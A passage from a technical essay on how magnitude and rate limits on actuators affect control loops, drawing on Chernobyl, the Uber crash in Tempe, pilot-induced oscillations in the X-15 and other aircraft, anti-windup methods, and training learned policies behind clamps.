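where each σ is a clamp. In the car, y₃ is the steering angle, y₂ combines it with the heading, and y₁ brings in the offset as well. Each inner clamp has a cap less than half the range over which the next clamp outwards passes its input unchanged. When the steering angle is large, the inner terms are therefore too small to reverse the output, and the controller straightens the wheels first, however far the car is from the lane centre. After a finite time the angle is small enough that the outer clamp no longer cuts anything off, and it never will again. The same then happens with y₂ and y₁, until no clamp is active and an ordinary linear law finishes the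 job. A single clamp on the total allows a huge offset to drown out the other terms, whereas Teel's inner clamps limit how much the offset can ask for.

*$L_p$-stabilization of integrator chains subject to input saturation using Lyapunov-based homogeneous design* (2014) points out that, in a controller with nested clamps, a persistent disturbance no larger than the inner clamps' caps can cancel what those clamps contribute. This leaves a clamped linear law, which fails for three or more integrators.

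Another common remedy is to lower the gain so that the controller rarely reaches its cap. Braslavsky and Middleton, in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, consider this useful for plants that are stable on their own, but warn that it causes sensitivity problems in unstable ones. They propose a controller based on the fastest possible return to the target, with a rule for switching to an ordinary linear controller near it.

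### Stein's warning

Gunter Stein, who worked on aircraft controls at Honeywell, gave a lecture in 1989 called *Respect the Unstable*. In the published version, Stein (2003) argues that control engineers know these facts but do not always act on them. When outputs are limited in either magnitude or rate, a loop around an unstable plant is stable only locally, meaning for small enough deviations.

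The X-29 was a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some subsonic speeds, its pitch deviations doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Stein simulated a controller for it with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small commands, but once the surfaces reached their rate limit, a very slightly larger command made it diverge. The real X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident, so an unstable aircraft can be flown safely if it stays within the range of states from which its controls can recover it.

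Stein's other main example is Chernobyl. The reactor was stable at its rated 3,200 megawatts of heat, but at low power, extra steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules set a floor of 700 megawatts, but no reliable hardware enforced it. On the night of the accident in 1986, power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back to 200 by pulling out control rods until only six to eight remained in the core, although the rules required at least 30. They also disabled several automatic shutdown circuits. When steam began to build up during a test, the power controller drove in all three available banks of rods at full speed. Stein calls this "too little control authority, applied too slowly". Stein estimates that the deviation in power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second during the final rise, which means it doubled in less than half a second.

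Stein describes this interpretation as very simplified. It leaves out that the rods' graphite tips briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered the core, a design flaw that later investigations stressed. But it shows how a plant can leave its recoverable region without any actuator breaking down, since the operators had used up most of their control range before the emergency began.

Designers should limit the commands that operators give to the stabilising controller, and check that the worst expected disturbance cannot push the plant out of its recoverable region. For a learned policy, this favours the capped correction from the previous section.

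### The crash in Tempe

A limit can also block a protective action in a plant that is not unstable. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and gave more technical detail in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

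Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could change to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the system entered a phase called action suppression, in which it held back its planned braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked whether the danger was real. It did not alert the operator when this phase began. If it still could not avoid the collision within the limits after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber said that false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

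A clamp would have reduced a 9 m/s² braking request to 7 m/s², whereas Uber's design replaced it with no emergency braking.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. Over the next four seconds the system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. It discarded her earlier positions each time it changed the classification, so it could not determine that she was crossing. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected that she was in the car's path, and suppression began. Suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

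We can estimate from the recorded speeds how much the limits worsened the outcome. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres per second. In the table, we assume that the brakes follow the command exactly.

| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s |
| Immediate braking under both of Uber's limits | 15.5 m/s |
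| The same, with braking allowed to change at 20 m/s³ | 10.4 m/s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 7.8 m/s |
| 9 m/s² at once, about what police judged the car capable of | Stops just short |

The limit on the rate of change mattered more than the cap. At 5 m/s³, the car would have reached the woman before its braking got to 7 m/s². Real brakes take time to build up force, so the last row is optimistic, but Volvo's simulations had similar results. The SUV had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated this system with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour.

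Even so, the braking limits came into play only because the system recognised the danger so late. When it first classified the object as a bicycle, 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was still about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both limits. The system didn't brake because it predicted that the bicycle would stay in the next lane.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of distraction by a personal phone, which had been streaming a television show. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to counter their complacency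 as contributing factors. It also listed the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not include the braking design in its statement of probable cause, but it found separately that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risks of testing on public roads.

The design relied on the operator to act during the same second in which the system held back. Under the time-to-harm test, the operator had to detect the danger without any signal from the system, even though the system had already detected it.

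Uber later removed action suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's system switched on. According to the NTSB, it also raised the limit on the rate of change of acceleration to 20 m/s³, and Uber reported no increase in false hard braking. Uber's finding covers tests at up to 25 miles per hour, so it doesn't show how often false alarms would occur at the speed of the Tempe crash.

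### Where doing little is safe

An output limit makes a plant safer only if smaller outputs are safer. That is usually true of a robot arm with brakes that hold it in place, or of a tank whose pumps can stop. A car can tolerate weak outputs for a while on an empty straight road, but not when it is heading for a pedestrian. The braking it then needs depends on its speed and its distance from the pedestrian, and a fixed limit doesn't adjust for either.

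A balancing robot cannot stay safe for long by doing little. Stein illustrates this with a stick balanced on the hand. If the stick's mass is at the top, at height L, its lean grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity. A humanoid robot standing still behaves much like this stick. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its ankles, the rate is 3.3 per second, and a small lean doubles in about 0.2 seconds.

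The robot corrects its lean by using its ankles to shift the point where its feet press on the ground. Let x be how far its centre of mass has moved forward of the ankles, v its forward speed, p the position of the pressure point and ω the growth rate. The combination z = x + v/ω then obeys

dz/dt = ω(z − p).

This is the runaway plant from the start of the section, with p as the capped output. If the feet reach 12 centimetres in front of and behind the ankles, the robot can recover without stepping only while |z| is below 12 centimetres. When standing upright, it can recover from a shove that sets it moving at up to 0.40 metres per second.

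For a 60-kilogram robot, using the full length of the feet takes about 70 newton-metres of ankle torque. If an engineer clamps the torque at 35 newton-metres as a precaution against what a learned policy might do, the centre of pressure can move only six centimetres. A shove that sets the robot moving faster than 0.20 metres per second will then topple it unless it steps. Stepping takes strong, fast leg movements, which a clamp on all the joints would also weaken. Cutting the power, the usual emergency stop for an industrial arm, makes the robot fall.

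## How rate limits can cause oscillation

A rate limit both weakens and delays a controller's corrections, whereas a magnitude limit only weakens them. If a correction is late enough, it pushes the plant when the plant is already returning, which makes the next swing larger than the last. Engineers learned most of what they know about this problem from aircraft, including several that crashed.

### A sine wave through a rate limiter

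Suppose a controller commands A·sin(ωt), a swing of amplitude A at a frequency of ω radians per second. The command changes fastest as it crosses zero, at a rate of Aω. A limiter with maximum rate R passes the command unchanged if Aω is at most R, so the limiter's effect depends only on Aω/R.

*Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* (Marino and Sodja, 2026) describes how the output's response to a sinusoidal command changes with the ratio of the command's maximum rate to the rate limit, R. Just above a ratio of 1, the output falls behind on the steep part of the wave, catches up before the command's peak, and follows the command until the next steep part. Above 1.38, it catches up only after the peak, so its own peak is lower. Above 1.86, it never follows the command. When the output meets the command, the command is already moving the other way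 faster than R, so the output reverses and moves toward it at R, producing a triangle wave.

The size and delay of this triangle wave follow from a little geometry. In half a cycle, which lasts π/ω seconds, the output travels from its lowest point to its highest at the rate R, so its peak is P = πR/(2ω). It turns round when it meets the command, which has fallen from A to P by then. If φ is the angle of the cycle that has passed since the command's peak, then A·cos φ = P, and the phase lag is

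φ = arccos(πR/(2Aω)).

For the gain, engineers keep only the part of the triangle wave that is a sine at the original frequency, because most plants respond weakly to the faster parts. That sine has 8/π² times the triangle's peak, so

gain = (8/π²)·P/A = 4R/(πAω).

The gain and the lag together make up the limiter's describing function. The triangle wave persists only if the command is falling at least as fast as R when the two meet, so Aω·sin φ ≥ R. Substituting for φ gives the threshold, Aω/R ≥ √(1 + π²/4), or about 1.86.

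| Aω/R | Gain | Phase lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 16° |
| 1.86 | 0.68 | 32° |
| 2 | 0.64 | 38° |
| 3 | 0.42 | 58° |
| 5 | 0.25 | 72° |
| 10 | 0.13 | 81° |

### How lag makes a swing grow

A loop's phase margin is the extra phase lag it can take before it oscillates. Engineers measure it at the frequency where a signal comes back from one trip round the loop at its original size, and 45 degrees is a common benchmark. When the peak rate of a sinusoidal command is twice the rate limit, the limiter adds 38 degrees of lag. At three times the limit, it adds more than 45.

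In a feedback loop, a late correction lets the error grow, so the controller issues a larger command. That raises Aω/R, which increases the lag further. Small signals don't cause this, because the limiter has no effect when Aω/R is below 1.

A comparison with the phase margin is only a rough guide, because the limiter also lowers the gain, which changes the frequency of the oscillation. An oscillation sustains itself if a signal returns from a trip round the loop at the same size and in step. Let the complex number L(jω) describe the gain and phase of the whole loop without the limiter. With negative feedback, the condition is that the describing function times L(jω) equals −1. For a triangle wave, A and R cancel out of the real part, which leaves

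Re L(jω) = −π²/8 ≈ −1.23.

If the real part of L never falls that low, the method predicts no oscillation of this kind. R does not appear in the condition, so a faster actuator cannot remove the oscillation. It only makes the oscillation larger, which means it takes a larger disturbance to start it.

The trusted lane keeper from earlier commands a sideways acceleration of −(y + 2·dy/dt), where y is the car's offset in metres. Without a limiter, it has a generous phase margin of 76 degrees. Suppose a limiter keeps the acceleration from changing faster than R metres per second cubed. The real part of L is −1/ω², which reaches −1.23 at 0.90 radians per second, so the method predicts a weave with a period of 7.0 seconds. The exact solution has a period of 6.9 seconds, with the car swinging 1.73R metres to either side. A weave of this shape dies out if it is smaller than that and grows indefinitely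 if it is larger.

The limiter adds 61 degrees of lag in this weave, which is less than the loop's phase margin of 76 degrees at 2.1 radians per second. But the limiter also lowers the loop's gain, which slows the oscillation to 0.9 radians per second. At that frequency, 61 degrees of added lag is enough to sustain the oscillation.

A car that starts at rest recovers only if it is within about 3.7R metres of the lane centre. The table compares this distance with the protection the same rate limit gives against a faulty policy.

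| Rate limit R | Shortest time in which permitted commands move the car one metre | Largest offset from which the lane keeper recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s³ | 1.4 s | 7.4 m |
| 1 m/s³ | 1.8 s | 3.7 m |
| 0.5 m/s³ | 2.3 s | 1.85 m |
| 0.25 m/s³ | 2.9 s | 0.92 m |

Each halving of the rate limit delays harm only a little, but it halves the distance from which the lane keeper can recover. Nothing in this car grows exponentially, so a different controller could recover from every offset under the same limit. However, the rate limit clamps the output's rate of change instead of the output itself, which adds an integrator and makes the car a chain of three integrators. No clamped linear controller can recover such a chain from every state.

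### Pilots in the loop

Pilots also form part of a feedback loop, since they watch the aircraft's motion and move the stick to correct it. When their corrections keep the motion going, it is called a pilot-induced oscillation. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995) describes effects ranging from annoying motion to danger for the aircraft and crew. At the time, the US military standard for flying qualities did not address actuator rate limits.

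Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, analyse one of the earliest well-documented oscillations that involved a rate limit. On 8 June 1959, Scott Crossfield flew the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on its first flight, an unpowered glide. Shortly before landing, the aircraft began to pitch violently up and down. The horizontal tail could move at no more than 15 degrees per second, and its recorded position was a triangle wave at about 3.3 radians per second. At that frequency, a command with an amplitude of 3 degrees stays within the limit. At 9 degrees, the peak commanded rate is about twice the limit (Aω/R ≈ 2). At 15 degrees, it is 3.3 times the limit, and the tail lags the command by 62 degrees of phase. The usual linear criteria did not predict the oscillation, and most of them put the aircraft in the best class for handling.

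Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021), in *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, modelled the same landing with a simple pilot model that moves the tail in proportion to the pitch error. Without a rate limit, the loop is stable until the pilot's gain reaches 7.1 times its baseline. With the limit, a self-sustaining oscillation, or limit cycle, can occur at gains of 2.4 times the baseline and above. (The condition on the real part of L, applied to their model of the airframe, gives about 2.5.) Between 2.4 and 7.1, the aircraft can either fly steadily or oscillate. In simulation, a small disturbance died out, but a larger one started an oscillation that did not stop. An oscillation that began at a high gain continued until the gain fell below 2.4. Letting the tail move faster did not change this threshold, but a larger disturbance was then needed to start the oscillation.

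A rate limit can sometimes improve how an aircraft handles. In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a test aircraft with adjustable behaviour under seven rate limits, from 10 to 157 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell describe one configuration that responded very quickly and resisted oscillation until the limit was extremely low. On a scale where lower is better, a pilot rated it 2 with a limit of 20 degrees per second and 4 without a limit. The pilot made short, small inputs that seldom reached the limit, and the limit made the aircraft's response less abrupt. Klyde and Mitchell conclude that rate limiting can trigger a pilot-induced oscillation, that an oscillation can also begin for other reasons and then cause rate limiting, and that severe rate limiting can occur without oscillation.

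When a rate limit contributes to an oscillation, it is hard to divide responsibility for a crash between the pilot and the limiter. A prototype of the American YF-22 fighter crashed in 1992, and Saab lost two of its JAS 39 Gripen fighters, one of them in 1993. All three accidents involved pilot-induced oscillations. In *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators*, Hess and Snell (1997) write that rate saturation has been "implicated" in the YF-22 crash and "possibly" in the 1993 Gripen crash. Nguyen and colleagues are more definite about the Gripen, reporting that intensive demands for pitch and roll overloaded the elevons, the surfaces that control both. In their account, the pilot made a series of large, fast commands, which is a natural reaction to an aircraft that seems unresponsive, and the limiter caused the delay that made it seem that way. The Gripen is also highly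 unstable without its control system, so there was little time for late corrections.

The YF-22 crash prompted the Air Force research programme for which Klyde, McRuer and Myers wrote their report. After the Gripen crashes, Saab developed and patented a control scheme to reduce the effects of rate limiting.

### Sudden jumps

A loop with a rate limiter can have two steady responses to the same repeated command, one with little or no limiting and one with a lot. As the command slowly gets faster or larger, the loop stays in the first response until that response no longer exists, then jumps to the second. Engineers call this jump resonance, and a pilot gets no warning before the aircraft starts to respond differently. When the command gets slower or smaller again, the loop stays in the second response past the point where it first jumped.

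In the X-15 model of Nguyen and colleagues, with a pilot gain of 1.5 and a pitch command of 2 degrees, rate limiting begins at 2.90 radians per second. Just above that frequency, the lag increases abruptly. After a large disturbance, limiting can also occur at any frequency down to 2.71. They found a wider range of frequencies with two possible responses in a model of the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, which suffered a pilot-induced oscillation while landing on its last test flight. With a time delay of 0.4 seconds and a large stick command, two stable responses existed between 1.19 and 1.58 radians per second. They were almost 180 degrees out of phase, so the aircraft moved in nearly opposite directions in the two responses.

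Duda's open-loop onset point criterion tests for this danger. The engineer picks a command amplitude, finds the lowest frequency at which the limiter becomes active with the loop closed, and plots the open loop's gain and phase at that frequency on a chart. If the gain is high and the phase lag is already large, the point falls in the region for aircraft prone to oscillation, because the limiter's extra lag is likely to set off a jump.

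The X-15's point lies well outside the boundary with a faster tail, limited to 22.5 degrees per second, but very close to it with the real limit of 15. The standard procedure finds only the onset at 2.90 radians per second. Nguyen and colleagues showed that a second onset, at 2.71, falls inside the boundary. A test that only approaches the limit gently would miss this second onset.

Real actuators also need time to reverse, because their acceleration is limited. Marino and Sodja, at Delft University of Technology, derived describing functions for the two limits together, extending a 2024 version. When the rate limit R is severe enough to produce a triangle wave, an acceleration limit R_A rounds off the corners and delays the output by another R/R_A seconds. For a tail surface that needs 0.2 seconds to reach full speed, this adds 38 degrees of lag at 3.3 radians per second, as much as the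 rate limiter adds at a ratio of 2. A rate limit alone can cause at most 90 degrees of lag, but the two together can cause up to 180. When the acceleration limit is very strict, the actuator never reaches its maximum speed, so rate limiting would not appear in a record of its speed, although in their model the rate limit still adds to the lag.

Describing functions treat every signal as a sine wave, so they can indicate an oscillation without showing whether a given gust will start it. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Actuator-Induced Nonlinear Dynamics in Gust Load Alleviation and Active Flutter Suppression*, use exact solutions instead, which are also possible for the lane keeper above. They found coexisting stable and unstable limit cycles in models of flexible wings with controls that counteract gusts and flutter. They are preparing laboratory tests with a flexible beam.

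### The loss of the X-15-3

The third X-15 had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains in flight. The aircraft needed very different gains in thick air and at the edge of space, and the MH-96 set them without measuring the air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept that oscillation below a preset size. It flew on 65 flights, and pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s, and higher in thin air.

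The design left almost no margin for extra lag. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer was meant to detect. The gain changer then raised the gain when it should have lowered it, and the loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the servos, which drive the control surfaces, reached their maximum rate, and after that it sustained itself. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could take away control of the other. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch was using all the available control.

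*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the aircraft's last flight, on 15 November 1967. The carrier aircraft released it at 10:30:07, with Major Michael Adams as pilot. One minute later, at a height of about 27 kilometres, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required the equipment to pass environmental tests. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, then carried out a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre. The wings banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

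Near the top of the climb, at about 80 kilometres, Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. He did not correct the drift, and Barshi and colleagues think he was misreading an instrument with two display modes. He also forgot to switch off the MH-96. Ground controllers had evidence of the malfunctions but kept reporting that the flight looked good. At 10:34:01, Adams reported that he was in a spin.

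The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, mostly blame the way the MH-96 adapted. They simulated the aircraft and its controller, modelling the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the tail surfaces. Much like the real aircraft, the simulated one drifted in heading, left its planned path and spun, and its adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. They conclude that the failure changed the aircraft so much that the adjustable gains were still inadequate. When they simulated a modern adaptive controller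 instead, it completed the manoeuvre despite the same failure. They claim that with such a controller, every X-15 flight would have been safe.

NASA reopened the case because it is the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, as *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) notes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data, which Dydek and colleagues had described as unavailable. NASA's reviewers trace the loss of control to the electrical fault, the instruments and the decisions of the pilot, Adams, and ground controllers. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the limit cycle, and name the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They think Adams could probably have prevented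 the oscillation by switching the system off.

The two sides disagree about what the adaptive element did wrong. Dydek and colleagues argue that it failed to compensate for a damaged aircraft and that better adaptation would have saved the flight. In NASA's account, the aircraft was already in serious trouble for other reasons when oscillation in the high-gain loop broke it apart. NASA's account fits the recorded sequence of events better. Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80% loss in their simulation, which did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. They also describe an actuator model with limits on deflection but mention none on rate, so their new controller's success is weak evidence of how it would have behaved with the surfaces moving at their maximum rate.

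### Remedies and their costs

The lag arises because an ordinary rate limiter keeps moving in the old direction until it meets the command. A phase-compensated limiter reverses sooner. Hess and Snell describe a simple version that differentiates the command, clamps its rate of change, and adds the clamped changes back up. Its output rises and falls when the command does, so for a sine wave the lag is zero. Its gain is about the same as the ordinary limiter's, 0.61 at a ratio of 2. In their example, where a loop follows a command of 3 radians per second under heavy limiting, an ordinary limiter adds a delay of 0.55 seconds and theirs adds 0.12 seconds.

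The drawback is that the output can end up offset from the command. If a command jumps up by ten degrees and then returns slowly, the limiter passes only a little of the jump but all of the return, so its output ends up almost ten degrees too low. With this limiter in the lane keeper above, the describing function no longer predicts a growing weave, but a car that starts at rest 1.8 metres off centre stays there. When the controller switches on, its command jumps, the limiter blocks nearly all of the jump, and then nothing changes. Hess and Snell therefore add an integrator to the controller, which removes such leftover errors but slightly reduces the stability margins even when no limiting occurs. Their analysis also assumes that the loop stays stable while it is saturated, which an engineer has to check separately.

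Adaptive controllers need a further safeguard. When a limiter holds back the output, the plant responds less than expected, and a controller that is still learning may adapt as if the plant had changed. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that avoids this by measuring the difference between the output it computed and the output the limiter passed. The adaptive law treats that difference as a known disturbance and does not learn from it. The paper proves that all signals stay bounded, and reports that similar adaptive designs without the correction became unstable in simulation. Dydek and colleagues' redesign for the X-15 applies the same idea to magnitude limits only.

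Gaudio and colleagues implement their rate limit with a filter that adds lag, which requires a more complicated controller. Their proof also requires known bounds on how far the plant may differ from its model. Boundedness does not guarantee safety, because a bounded swing can still be large enough to break a wing.

### Learned policies behind a new limiter

Suppose a company trains a policy in a simulator whose actuators respond instantly, then adds a rate limiter. If the policy multiplies the error by a gain k, and the error oscillates with amplitude E and angular frequency ω, the limiter takes effect when k·E·ω exceeds the rate limit R. Doubling the gain therefore halves the error amplitude at which limiting begins. Training often produces high gains because sharp responses earn more reward in a simulator without delays.

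A rate limit can also block small corrections when a policy's commands are jittery. Suppose a policy acts 20 times a second and its commanded acceleration alternates by 0.1 m/s² above and below the value it needs. Under a limit of 0.5 m/s³, the limited output can change by only 0.025 m/s² per step. It rises on one step and falls on the next, and doesn't follow any slow correction smaller than the jitter.

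A pilot who recognises the oscillation can let go of the stick, which opens the feedback loop, but a learned policy keeps correcting unless its training included such oscillations or a monitor switches it off.

These conclusions come from studies of human pilots and of controllers with simple equations. A neural network's gain varies with the state, so no single calculation can show whether its loop will oscillate. The safest course is to train the policy with the limiter in place and give it the limiter's last output, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues did in their driving simulator. Anyone who later tightens the limit has to repeat the tests, using disturbances large enough to keep the limiter active for several swings. The tests should also slowly raise the size and frequency of the disturbance and then lower them again, because after a jump the oscillation can persist under conditions that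 seemed safe while they were being raised.

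## Windup in classical and learned controllers

If a controller accumulates error while a limit holds its output, it must later clear the excess, and it usually pushes the plant the wrong way until it does. Engineers have had simple remedies for this problem, called windup, since the 1960s. Learned policies have similar problems, some of which arise during training.

### A tank that overfills

A proportional-integral or PI controller adds two terms. One is proportional to the present error e, the target minus the measurement. The other is proportional to all the error accumulated so far:

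v(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(s)ds.

The integral term removes errors that the proportional term would leave. If a tank leaks steadily, a purely proportional controller settles slightly below the target, because it runs the pump only when there is an error. The integral term keeps growing until the error is zero.

A pump can raise or lower the level of a tank by at most 1 centimetre a minute. If y is the level in centimetres above its starting point and time is in minutes, then y′ = u with |u| ≤ 1. The gains are Kp = 1 and Ki = 0.5, and an operator raises the target by 10 centimetres.

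The command starts at 10, so the pump runs at its limit and the level is simply y = t. The error is 10 − t, which accumulates to 10t − t²/2, and the command is

v = 10 − t + 0.5·(10t − t²/2) = 10 + 4t − t²/4.

After ten minutes the level is exactly on target and the error is zero. But the accumulated error is 50, so the command is 25 times the limit and the pump keeps filling the tank. As the level rises above the target, the error becomes negative and slowly reduces the accumulated total. The command falls to 1 only after 18 minutes, when the level is 18 centimetres, 8 above the target.

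The level peaks at 18.1 centimetres, whereas the same controller without a limit would have overshot only to 12.1. The controller then winds up in the other direction and drains the tank to 5.9 centimetres. The level stays within half a centimetre of the target only after about 35 minutes. If the rim is at 15 centimetres, the tank overflows even though the pump never exceeded its limit.

### Anti-windup methods

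Conditional integration stops the integral term from accumulating while the output is at a limit and the error would push it further past that limit. In the tank, the integral term then stays at zero during filling, so the command is 10 − y and the pump starts to slow down at a level of 9. The level peaks at 10.2. The direction of the error matters because a controller that froze its memory at every limit could freeze a harmful value. With an integral term stuck at 25, the tank's pump would run at full speed until the level was 24 centimetres above the target.

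Engineers can also cap the integral term itself. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) gives 50% to 80% of the actuator's range as a typical cap. At 80%, the tank's level peaks at 10.5 centimetres. But the capped integral term can no longer cancel a large steady disturbance. If the tank leaks 0.9 centimetres a minute, the level stays 0.1 centimetres too low permanently.

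Back-calculation feeds the difference between the applied and the commanded output into the memory. If z is the integral term, so that v = Kp·e + z, then

dz/dt = Ki·e + ρ·(sat(v) − v).

Within the limits, sat(v) equals v and this is an ordinary PI controller. When v exceeds the cap, the last term is negative and reduces the memory at a rate that depends on ρ. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a discrete-time version, which adds ρ times the sum of all past differences between sat(v) and v to the command. The sum stops at the previous step because the present difference depends on the command still being computed.

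| Controller for the tank | Level when the command returns to the limit | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| PI, no correction | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| Back-calculation, ρ = 0.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Back-calculation, ρ = 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Back-calculation, ρ = 1 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Integral term capped at 0.8 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Conditional integration | 9.0 | 10.2 |

Another design builds the memory from applied outputs. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath et al., 2026) uses this design in a speed controller for electric vehicles. The controller's memory is a running average of the capped feedback signal, so it cannot grow far beyond what the motor can deliver. In the tank, this design is identical to back-calculation with ρ = 0.5.

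A controller can also compute only a change in output and add it to the last output that reached the plant. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) describes this for optimisation algorithms that run as controllers, for example to adjust power-grid generators step by step towards the lowest cost. With short steps, a controller of this kind begins to slow the tank's pump at a level of 8, and the level peaks at 10.1. It needs a measurement of the applied output at every step, but not the values of the limits, which may vary over time. Lawrence and colleagues prefer to compute the whole command afresh, because adding up changes carries any noise in the commands forward to later steps.

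Anti-windup can also affect which input a controller converges to. Hauswirth and colleagues report a proof that, for a plant that settles quickly, back-calculation leads an optimising controller to the best input within the limits. The proof requires the optimisation problem to be convex, which ensures that any local optimum is also the best overall.

Lawrence and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose ρ. They treat the controller as a very small neural network whose weights are the three usual gains and ρ, followed by a clamp. Training can adjust ρ only using the period after the output has left a limit, while the stored differences still affect the output. Before the output reaches a limit, ρ has no effect, and while the output is clamped, a small change in the weights doesn't change it. Training therefore has to include target changes large enough to reach the limit and episodes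 long enough to show the recovery.

### An underwater vehicle with both limits

Most classical anti-windup methods deal only with magnitude limits. Sarhadi tested whether equally simple corrections can also handle a rate limit, using a simulation of the REMUS, a small autonomous underwater vehicle. The controller steers the vehicle to a series of headings with a rudder that can turn at most 20 degrees either way, at up to 30 degrees per second. The rudder also responds with a short lag.

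One of the controllers had no integral term and commanded a rudder angle from the heading error and the turning rate. Without a correction, it became unstable, as did the other uncorrected controllers. This is windup in a broader sense, because even with a memoryless controller, the loop has memory through the rudder, whose position depends on earlier commands.

Sarhadi's correction subtracts four times the difference between the commanded and actual rudder angle from the command. If p is the original command and u_a the actual angle, this works out as

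u = (p + 4·u_a)/5.

The new command is a fifth as far from the rudder's actual position as the original command. A second controller, which did have an integral term, fed the same difference into its memory with the same gain of four.

Both corrected controllers followed the headings smoothly. Sarhadi compared them with model predictive control, which uses a model of the vehicle to plan the next second or so of rudder movements at every step, taking both limits into account. Model predictive control had a squared heading error about 4% larger than the corrected controllers had, but it moved the rudder 23% to 37% less. It also tolerated 1.45 seconds of extra delay, compared with 0.12 seconds for the corrected controller without an integral term and 0.37 seconds for the one with it.

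A single extra gain can therefore keep a loop stable when the limits would otherwise destabilise it, although an unexpected delay of a tenth of a second might remove this benefit for the simplest version. The evidence comes from a simulation of one vehicle with one rudder. Sarhadi gives no proof of stability and warns that the result may not carry over to other systems.

### A policy's mean can drift past the limit

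Something similar to windup can happen to the weights of a learned controller's network. Many training methods have the policy choose actions at random to discover which ones work. For each observation, the network outputs a mean action μ and a spread σ, and the training program draws the action from a bell curve with that mean and spread. A clamp then sets any action beyond the limit to the limit.

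*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (Williams, Schlossman and colleagues, 2021) explains how training can push a policy's mean action well past the output limit. If full output is the best action in some state, actions sampled inside the limit earn less than those sampled beyond it, so training moves the mean outwards. Once nearly every sample lies beyond the limit, they all have the same effect and earn the same reward, so training has no reason to move the mean back. With a limit of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 1.6 leaves only about one sample in 740 inside the limit, so the policy has practically stopped exploring.

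The correction adds a penalty to the training objective for each component of the action,

c·max(|μ| − 0.9, 0)²,

which is zero until the mean comes close to the limit. After each batch of data, the program doubles c if the average penalty is well above a target value and halves it if it is well below.

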